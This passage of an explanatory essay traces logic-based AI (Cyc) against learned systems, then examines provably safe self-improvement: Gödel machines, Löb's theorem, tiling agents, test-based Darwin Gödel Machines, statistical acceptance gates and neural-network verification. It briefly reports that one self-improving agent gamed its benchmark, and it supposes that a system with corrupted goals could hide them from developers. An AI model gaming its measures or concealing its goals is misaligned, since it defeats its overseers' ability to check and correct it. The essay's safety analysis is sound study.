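The system adds the denial, "the person is not smiling", and combines sentences two at a time. From the first two axioms it derives that people love their daughters, and therefore that this person loves this daughter. After about six more steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the denial and answers yes. It can then print the steps as its explanation.

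Nearly all of Cyc's axioms are true only by default, so its conclusions can be wrong even when every step is valid. A conclusion about parents, for example, may not hold for a parent who is asleep or angry. Lenat and Marcus therefore call Cyc's results arguments rather than proofs. Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to fail, because each added premise may have an exception.

Since arguments could fail, Cyc collected them for and against each answer and compared them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and suppose that most people there speak Basque at home. Fred's nationality is an argument that he speaks Spanish at home, and his city is an argument that he speaks Basque. Cyc ranks the second argument higher because it is more specific. Lenat had tried numerical certainty factors like MYCIN's, but dropped them because he found them unmanageable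 with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Speed was a harder problem. Cyc's language could express sentences such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", and no known general method reasons quickly with sentences like that. The team therefore added special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one type of problem. One handled relations such as "is located in" by storing all the consequences in advance, so it could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following a chain from city to state to country to planet. Others balanced chemical equations or solved quadratic equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

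Cyc's general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the staff noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

### Why Cyc gave up on global consistency

At first, every axiom in Cyc had to fit into a single description of the world. This had become very difficult by 1989, when there were more than 100,000 rules, because a rule could be true in one context and false in another. For example, "You can usually see people's noses" is true at dinner but false in a dark room, and "There are no Jedi" is false in *Star Wars*.

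The Cyc team responded by dividing the axioms into contexts, also called microtheories. *Microtheories*, a short account of the design, describes each one as internally consistent but allowed to conflict with the others, so nobody has to keep the whole collection consistent. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Contexts also saved work, because assertions within a context for 2023 didn't have to mention the year.

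However, the system can't freely move a fact from one context to another. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, the system needs a further rule to determine where Q holds. Lenat's method carried the original context's assumptions along with the fact, so the rule about noses would still include the condition that there is enough light when the system applied it to the dark room. This works only if somebody has written the assumption down. Copeland looked at an earlier stage of the project and found its treatment of the frame problem and of inconsistent beliefs disappointing.

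Cyc, the largest attempt to build a mind out of logic, did not remain a proof-based system for long. Its designers kept explicit sentences and valid steps, but in 1995 Lenat wrote that they had given up completeness "in return for expressiveness and efficiency". They had also given up consistency across the whole system, and later gave up general theorem proving. Strict logic failed inside the project first, and the looser version that replaced it didn't reach general capability either, so Cyc's fate is evidence about both.

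### The verdicts on Cyc

Liu concluded in 2025 that Cyc had failed to reach intellectual maturity and might never do so, and that Lenat's company, Cycorp, was so secretive that there was no evidence of general intelligence to examine. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses resembled the work of ordinary database and expert-system companies. Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning by itself in the mid-1990s, but this did not happen.

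Cyc's defenders point to its commercial use and its transparency. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) claims that large companies in healthcare, finance and energy relied on Cyc, and that it could explain its reasoning, unlike machine learning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. Doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system would list candidates for a clinical study and explain why it chose them. These are real uses, but they don't show that Cyc had general capability.

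In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agrees with the premise of Lenat's project, that an AI system needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. The logicists were right about this, since language models also contain a great deal of such knowledge, but they were wrong about how a machine would acquire it.

In a paper finished shortly before his death, Cyc's creator, Lenat, and his coauthor Marcus argue that language models are untrustworthy and that Cyc could correct them. Yet they concede that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it handled language less well than ChatGPT, and that it was often too slow for conversation. After four decades of work, Cyc had less breadth than chatbots that were less than a year old.

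### The learning side

Few people looking at neural networks in 1990 would have predicted that they would reach general capability first. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, an essay better known from its 1991 reprint, criticised both camps. He thought symbolic systems had become too rigid to handle exceptions, partly because their designers cared too much about consistency and provability. He wrote that these would eventually be proper concerns, but that the field was still too immature for them. In his view, neural networks learned a little but showed few signs of becoming smart. They were good at recognising patterns but poor at planning and parsing sentences, which he blamed on their uniform structure and the resulting lack of adequate short-term memory.

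Minsky predicted that neither approach would succeed alone. He thought a capable machine would need many different representations, with managers to switch between them when one got stuck. He argued that robots could assemble machinery because factories constrain what can happen, but couldn't help in a home, where objects and activities are too varied to define exactly.

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, wanted to do without central representations, so he built robots from layers of simple reactions, such as "move away from anything close". He argued that a robot should sense the world directly instead of consulting a stored model of it. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty soda cans. Herbert closed its hand when something interrupted a beam between its fingers, rather than planning the grasp. Brooks expected that engineers could work up from insect-like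 machines to human-level ones. The approach led to robust robots, including commercial vacuum cleaners, but nobody has reached general capability by adding more layers of reactions.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build in human knowledge, and how general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better each time. This is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand at 60 facts a day. It is less clear evidence against proof, because Sutton named both learning and search as methods that keep improving with more computing power, and a SAT solver is a search program that never returns a wrong answer if its code has no bugs.

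Language models are the strongest evidence for the learning half of Sutton's claim. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic without further training, whereas earlier networks had usually needed separate training for each task. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, brought a more helpful successor to a mass audience.

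Language models come close to what McCarthy had said it would take to beat the logicists. They use a different method, work much better on everyday language, and aren't obviously logic in disguise. He could have replied that his bet concerned formalisms that express knowledge in a form people can communicate, and that a list of billions of weights isn't one. Minsky was partly wrong, since a single, fairly uniform type of network can do most of what he thought would need many representations. But language models can draw on the earlier text at every step, which gives them something like the short-term memory he had found missing. Developers also now connect them to search engines, calculators and other programs, as his mixed architecture would suggest.

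### How general are the current systems?

By 2026 the breadth of language models extended beyond fluent conversation. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also writes essays and computer code, slightly outscored the best specialised planner. Andrews and Sarkar noted that groups of language models also rival groups of human forecasters. No earlier system, whether it proved or guessed, had performed near the level of specialists at such unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each one.

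Language models' abilities are uneven, though. Gemini solved only about half as many of the planetary exploration tasks as the planner did, and the models still contradict themselves.

Whether this counts as general depends partly on the standard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long denied that it does. He and Lenat listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, including explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and recognising what it doesn't know, and judged that the models of 2023 struggled with most of them. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then claimed there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Newer models handle examples like this correctly, but that doesn't show they have all sixteen abilities. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that systems trained mainly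 to predict text lack an adequate model of the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence.

Both objections set a higher standard than competence across many unrelated tasks. Judged on that competence alone, learned heuristic systems are clearly ahead, and nobody has presented a proof-based system that comes close.

### What the order of arrival can show

The systems in this history differ in too many ways to support the conclusion that guessing, or even inconsistency, makes a system general.

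| System | How it reaches conclusions | Where its content came from | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Rules of thumb | Specialists, by hand | Choose antibiotics |
| Herbert | Fixed reactions | Engineers, by hand | Collect soda cans |
| Leela Chess Zero | Learned judgement and search | Games against itself | Play chess |
| Cyc | Valid steps from default premises | Staff, by hand | Answer questions where it has axioms |
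| Large language model | Learned habits | A vast range of human text | Many unrelated tasks |

MYCIN, Herbert and Leela all worked without proof, and all were narrow. Like language models, Leela learned its judgement and sometimes contradicted itself, but it was trained only on chess. The wider range of material that language models learned from best explains why they are more general than Leela. Cyc tolerated contradictions between its contexts, but this didn't make it general.

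The approaches also differed in how much money and computing power they received. Cyc's $200 million over forty years comes to about $5 million a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, a single model, had cost more than $100 million. Nobody has spent comparable sums on a system that learns its premises from a large part of the world's text and then derives its conclusions from them. Such a system might not have worked, but there is no record of anyone trying one.

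The human brain is a second general system that relies on heuristics, and it long predates computers. People learn most of what they know without proof and hold inconsistent beliefs throughout their lives, so general capability doesn't require provable correctness. The brain is weaker additional evidence than it seems, though, because it and language models aren't independent examples. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have inherited some of their generality from people. Evolution also had no way to produce a mind that worked by formal proof, because such a mind would have had to develop from animals that already worked by habit.

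The slower approach may still succeed, as neural networks eventually did. Minsky recalled that in the 1960s heuristic programs quickly outclassed neural networks, which needed more memory and computing power than anyone then had. An observer in 1970 who judged the two by their results so far would have dismissed neural networks.

Cheaper computers may not help proof-based systems as much as they helped neural networks, because a general theorem prover whose search grows exponentially gains little from a machine that is a thousand times faster. But writing down premises could take much less work, because language models can now do some of it. Lenat and Marcus proposed having a language model translate ordinary text into Cyc's logical language, so that Cyc could check each new sentence against what it could already prove or disprove.

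This went wrong in their trial with GPT-3, which they asked to translate into logic a question about whether someone had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day in 2022. The translation looked nearly right, but in it the date touched the blue object. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but some of those that remained would be harder to spot, and Cyc could catch only the ones that conflicted with its existing knowledge base.

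## Must a self-improving system prove that each change is safe?

So far, history supports Fox and Sotala's 2013 prediction that teams free to use heuristics would build general AI before anyone finished a provably safe design. They were criticising the Singularity Institute's plan, which they summed up as developing a perfect theory of safe AI and then using it to build a general system before anyone else built one.

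In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala also doubted that the institute's finished system would be provably safe. Its builders would need heuristics to make the ideal design run on real computers, they would make mistakes, and the proof itself might be wrong. The system would then need the same protections as a heuristic one, so Fox and Sotala wanted researchers to develop those protections alongside the ideal design. They compared a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving measures that are 40% likely to work, which gives a 16% chance of a good outcome.

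They conceded that a provable design could be the right goal, even with little chance of success, if the first general AI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation. But they thought nobody knew whether this would happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied in the comments that the 40% was imaginary. A self-improving system might change itself a billion times, and if each change carried its own small chance of corrupting the system's goals, it would almost certainly fail eventually. He thought a designer who was content with a 40% chance of success would never examine the problem closely enough to notice this. He said he was trying to avoid a separate risk at each change, not to achieve perfect safety. He thought exact methods might make this possible because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment.

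### How small risks add up

Suppose each change has a probability p of corrupting the system's goals, independently of the others. The chance that none of n changes corrupts them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the chance of corruption is 63% after a million changes. After a billion, the chance that the goals are still uncorrupted is about 1 in 10^434.

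The total risk stays small if the risk of each change shrinks fast enough. Suppose the i-th change has a risk of 10^−6/i², so the second is a quarter as risky as the first and the third is a ninth as risky. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... converges to π²/6, so the total risk stays below 1.645 × 10^−6 however many changes the system makes.

| Number of changes | Total risk at one in a million each | Total risk at 10^−6/i² for the i-th |
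|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.644 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.645 in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | Almost 100% | 1.645 in a million |

So failure isn't certain just because every change carries some risk. But the shrinking schedule is very demanding, since it allows a risk of only 10^−12 at the thousandth change and 10^−24 at the billionth.

Yudkowsky's argument works even without full independence, as long as the next change always has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing failure, however well the earlier ones went. That assumption fails when the changes share a single source of risk. Suppose every change has to pass the same proof checker, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw and accepts only safe changes if it has none. The total risk is at most 1%, whether the system makes ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky hoped to get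 this kind of safety from proof.

The changes a heuristic system makes might also share a risk, because its training might give it goals that survive either all ordinary changes or none of them. Nobody in the 2013 exchange had data on this, because they had no self-improving system to study.

The calculation also assumes that every failure is permanent. Developers who keep old versions can restore one when they notice a problem. Suppose they catch 999 of every 1,000 bad changes, which lowers the risk of permanent failure per change from one in a million to one in a billion. The total risk is then 0.1% over a million changes, but still 63% over a billion. Developers might also catch fewer bad changes over time if a system with corrupted goals learned to hide them.

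One commenter recommended several layers of protection, each fallible, because a misbehaving system would have to get past them all. Another commenter thought that a system far cleverer than its designers would find a single weakness that defeated every layer. Yudkowsky accepted such layers only as fallbacks, which might reveal the main approach's failure in time to abandon it.

### The Gödel machine

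*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a proof searcher, a set of axioms, and a problem solver, which can be any learning program. The axioms describe the program's initial code, how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the designers know about the program's surroundings, and which rewards and costs it can expect. The program tries to maximize a utility function, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

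The machine improves itself in four steps:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a proposed rewrite and a proof about it.
2. These programs can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording something they have read from the machine's memory. They therefore can't write an invalid line.
3. A checking routine looks for one particular conclusion, that starting the rewrite at a stated time gives higher utility than continuing to search.
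4. If the proof reaches that conclusion before the stated time, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine could earn a reward every time it pressed a lever, but it starts with a problem solver that needs a very long set-up phase. A short proof can show that it should stop the set-up and start pressing. The proof only needs to establish which choice would bring more reward, not how much either would bring.

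Schmidhuber proved that each rewrite is the best available, in the sense that the machine must first prove it better than continuing to search, which includes every rewrite it might find later. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain that prevents a larger one. The machine's proof must also allow for any further changes the new code will make, which is why the design bears on Yudkowsky's problem. All the changes depend on the same axioms, so the risk doesn't begin afresh with each one.

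Those axioms have to be true as well as consistent. If one of them was that people in corridors never run, the delivery robot could prove that a rewrite is worthwhile even though it would make the robot knock people over. The proof also concerns utility, which matches safety only if the designers have included every harm they care about in the utility function.

The search for proofs is the main practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's first proof searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs by assigning each a probability, which is much lower for longer programs. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a probability of 10^−20, and the searcher may take about 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one had found a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

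### Improvements that no proof reaches

A Gödel machine has to ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for every automatic gate, meaning a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. No such gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. The proof uses a proposed change that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, like the program that Panigrahy and Sharan used against their accurate system.

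A gate that flips coins does no better, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. A computer could work through every sequence of flips and calculate how likely the gate was to accept, which would turn it into an ordinary gate that makes no errors.

A gate that requires a proof in a sound system never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. For safety, missing improvements is better than accepting bad changes. But missing them also slows progress, which again raises Fox and Sotala's worry about competitors who accept changes without proof.

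Testing under a time limit avoids the impossibility result. A gate can run every candidate for a fixed number of steps and accept one that scores higher than the current version. The gate always measures the score within the limit correctly, but the system's real ability can still decline. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the first version solves all ten, but too slowly to score any points. The second version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the last. Its score rises from 0 to 1, although it can now solve only nine tasks. After five changes of this kind, the score has risen to 5, but the system can solve only those five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

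### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A Gödel machine that replaces itself with another proof-based system must prove something about what the new system will do. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult when the new system reasons the same way as the old one.

Suppose the delivery robot enters a corridor only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the corridor is safe. Its designers offer it a faster planner that follows the same rule and also uses T. Before it installs the planner, the robot has to prove that the planner will enter only safe corridors. It can easily prove that the planner will enter corridor A only if T proves that corridor A is safe. To finish the argument, it must also prove that if T proves corridor A is safe, then corridor A is safe. Anyone who trusts T would accept this, but Löb's theorem shows that T can prove it only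 if T can already prove that corridor A is safe.

To prove this, let P be the sentence "corridor A is safe", and suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". A standard trick gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, and from these two facts it can prove P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
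2. T combines this with the sentence we supposed it could prove, and gets "if T proves L, then P".
3. That is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can verify that it has proved L, so from step 2 it proves P.

If T could prove sentences of this kind for every corridor, it would prove that every corridor is safe, including one with a hole in the floor. The robot can still look for its own proof before each of the planner's decisions, but then the faster planner saves no time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why approving a successor is harder than approving an action. The first agent has to affirm every judgement its successor might make, although it can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

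A robot can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. If the robot's designers start with a system T and add an axiom stating that T is sound, the robot can approve a planner that uses T. But that planner can approve only successors that use something weaker than T. If the designers stack a hundred such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, the robot can have only a hundred generations of successors.

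In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for a way around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. They wanted agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. They found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Roughly, in one of them each agent reasons about an unspecified level in the hierarchy, so the sequence never reaches a bottom. These results show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out endless succession, but the agents are mathematical, and nobody has built a capable system from them.

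Later work took other approaches to self-reference. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of MIRI's research problems, builds on this work and on logical induction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the problem extends to the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The paper offers two logics that avoid this.

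*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) explores how to design an agent that has no reason to change its goals. An agent that judges the future by the goals it will have then can do well by adopting ones that are easier to achieve. If it instead judges the future by its present goals, and foresees how changing them would affect its behaviour, it will usually see changing them as a loss. The paper proves that every optimal policy for this second kind of agent leaves it essentially unmodified. But real systems don't plan optimally, and one that makes mistakes could still damage its goals by accident.

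Bill Hibbard objected to proof-based agents in general, arguing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that any proof about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. He made an exception for pure mathematics. His objection is strong against proofs about physical surroundings, such as corridors, but weaker against the proofs Yudkowsky had in mind, which are mostly about what a piece of code will do on a chip.

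Löb's theorem has little direct effect on today's language models, because they don't act on proofs in a fixed formal system. That also means they come with no guarantee about their successors. An engineer who wants such a guarantee can avoid the obstacle Löb's theorem poses by keeping one proof checker that the system may never alter. The system then doesn't have to prove that the checker is sound, but people have to trust that it is.

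### MIRI's change of course

By the time the tiling paper appeared, the Singularity Institute had become MIRI, and not all of its staff expected a clean design to produce general AI first. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant from MIRI said that the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. He thought this would look very different from a system whose designers had considered safety from the beginning. He had nevertheless moved from strategy to technical research that year, because he thought technical progress had to start.

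MIRI worked on these problems for several more years, and from about 2017 it added new research that it mostly kept private. At the end of 2020 it reported that the new research had largely fallen short of its hopes. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It had run short of time, as Fox and Sotala had warned, and turned to persuading governments to stop the race. It still held to the compounding argument and didn't adopt heuristic safety measures in place of proof.

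### Replacing proof with tests

The researchers who built self-improving systems gave up the proof requirement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that most changes cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent an extra tool may help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. So the paper's system makes the change and then tests it.

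The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Only the program around the language model changes, while the model's weights stay fixed.

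The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The gains carried over to a different benchmark and a newer language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks. With the newer model, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model.

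An agent in this project also gamed its measure, raising its score without solving the problem the measure was meant to detect. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws make the scores a poor measure of absolute skill. They cast less doubt on the improvement from the first agent to the last, because both used the same frozen model and so had the same chance of reproducing memorized answers.

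The archive also kept changes that lowered performance. Along the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both changes, so the agents that followed from them would not have been built. Keeping such changes is reasonable for 80 experimental agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, but it would be dangerous in a system that acted in the world after every change. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make a system's faults worse.

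Successors that make more of the system editable, or improve it faster, also rely on tests. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, but keeps the language models and the evaluation fixed. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents compare several test runs before they edit themselves, and a small open model's Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews such systems and finds that practical designs have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations.

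### A limit on the total chance of a bad change

Test scores depend partly on luck. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will typically score about 6 percentage points too high or too low on a 60-task test, so a system that tries many changes will sometimes accept one that is useless or harmful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit how often the system makes this mistake over its lifetime.

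One method sets a limit, say 5%, on the chance that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement, and gives each attempted change a share of that 5%. For example, the k-th attempt can get 5% divided by k(k + 1), so the first gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. For each attempt, the system settles on a candidate first, then compares it with the current version on fresh test cases. It accepts the candidate only if a change that was no improvement would produce results this good with a probability below that attempt's share. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are, so the total risk stays within the limit.

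The first schedule Wu and colleagues proposed divided the risk in proportion to 1/k², as in the calculation with 10^−6/i². The limit on the total risk holds whether or not the attempts are independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the argument that repeated changes must end in failure doesn't hold for the quantity under test.

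In a short demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the system propose two changes. They compared each candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first candidate was right and its parent wrong on 3,941 draws, while the reverse was true on 954, so the system accepted the change. For the second candidate, those counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the existing version. Two attempts are too few to show how the method performs over a long run.

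The statistical gate had mixed results in simulations. In one, a system that relied on quick tests accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while the gate accepted none in 2,000 runs. The gate needed about nine times as many test cases, and a simpler rule that tested each change at the 5% level, with no lifetime limit, also accepted none and needed slightly fewer test cases than the gate. In other simulations, the lifetime limit reduced the share of runs with errors from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect, and the system ended up performing worse because it also rejected useful changes.

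The number of test cases needed to confirm an improvement rises slowly with the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many cases are enough for one simple test. To have a 90% chance of accepting a change that adds one percentage point of accuracy, the first attempt needs about 236,000 cases and the billionth about 1.3 million. The size of the improvement matters far more. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a system can gain a full point at most a hundred times. A billion accepted improvements would have to average at most a billionth of the accuracy scale, and by the same formula a test for a gain that small would need more than 10^20 cases. A system judged by one fixed score would therefore run out of changes it could confirm long before it reached Yudkowsky's figure of a billion.

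The limit applies only to the score that the designers chose, so it doesn't restrict how much damage an accepted change can do in other ways. Suppose a new version of the delivery robot's software delivers 1% more parcels but hits a person once in every 10,000 trips. If the score counts only parcels, the new version scores higher and the gate should accept it. Adding injuries to the score would help only if the designers gave them enough weight and the tests included enough trips to observe them. If conditions change, for example when the robot moves to a busier building, the guarantee also lapses until someone shows that the tests are valid there too.

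The system also mustn't be able to change the gate that decides which of its changes to accept. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much risk remains in a protected layer that no accepted change may rewrite. A Gödel machine can replace even its proof searcher if it first proves the replacement worthwhile. The statistical version has no comparable way to approve changes to its own tests, so ordinary computer security has to protect them from the system being tested.

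## Can a trained network be proved safe?

The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 rely on tests, which cover only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification of a neural network instead proves a claim of the form "for every input in set A, the output lies in set B". For the delivery robot's door network, A might be the slightly brighter or darker versions of one photograph, and B the outputs that mean "closed". A single counterexample, an input in A whose output falls outside B, makes the claim false.

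The obstacle to proving a trained network safe is the amount of computation required. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because one pass through a network of fixed size always ends after a known number of steps.

### A network with two units

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose a network with two ReLUs sets the delivery robot's speed. The input x is the length of clear corridor ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the speed is

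y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The designers want a proof that the speed is never negative and never above 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation works out an interval for each quantity in turn. Since x is between 0 and 1, so is ReLU(x). The second unit's input, x − 0.5, is between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second output from the first then gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The interval [−0.5, 1] contains every speed the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove what the designers want. The method treats the two outputs as independent, although both units receive the same x. A speed of 1 would need x to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

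Splitting on the second unit recovers this information:

1. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0. Then y = x, which is between 0 and 0.5.
2. If x is above 0.5, the second unit outputs x − 0.5. Then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The speed therefore always lies in [0, 0.5], which proves the designers' claim. The first unit needs no split, because x is never negative.

Each ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to check. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

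As with SAT, the worst case isn't typical. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, first lets units break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a unit only occasionally. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

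### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verification programs in an annual competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 programs performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each program ran on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing raised a program's expected score only if its guesses were right more than about 94% of the time.

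The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines instead of between two numbers. In the speed example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below x − 0.5 and, for x between 0 and 1, never above x/2. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This proves the range [0, 0.5] without splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less well, so the program adjusts their slopes and splits units where the bounds are still too loose.

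The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

| Network's task | Weights | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Keeping a small drone stable | 275 | Under 30 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
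| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The drone network has only 275, but just two programs proved anything about it, probably because stability has to hold across a whole region of states and not only near one input. VGG16 is much larger, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. The shares solved aren't comparable between rows, since the people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

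No program proved any traffic-sign network robust, and in 36 of the 45 problems this was because the robustness claim was false. Finding this out before deployment is useful, but verification doesn't fix the network. Developers may have to train it differently before the claim is true and can be proved.

The programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another program produces a counterexample. One entrant, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the people who proposed these problems had removed most of those with counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" every time would probably have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require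 proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is a further difficulty because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while a chip rounds the result of each step. A claim that holds by a tiny margin in the mathematics can therefore fail on the chip.

Two researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write most of the second-place program, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers, though nobody has proved its code correct.

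### The distance to language models

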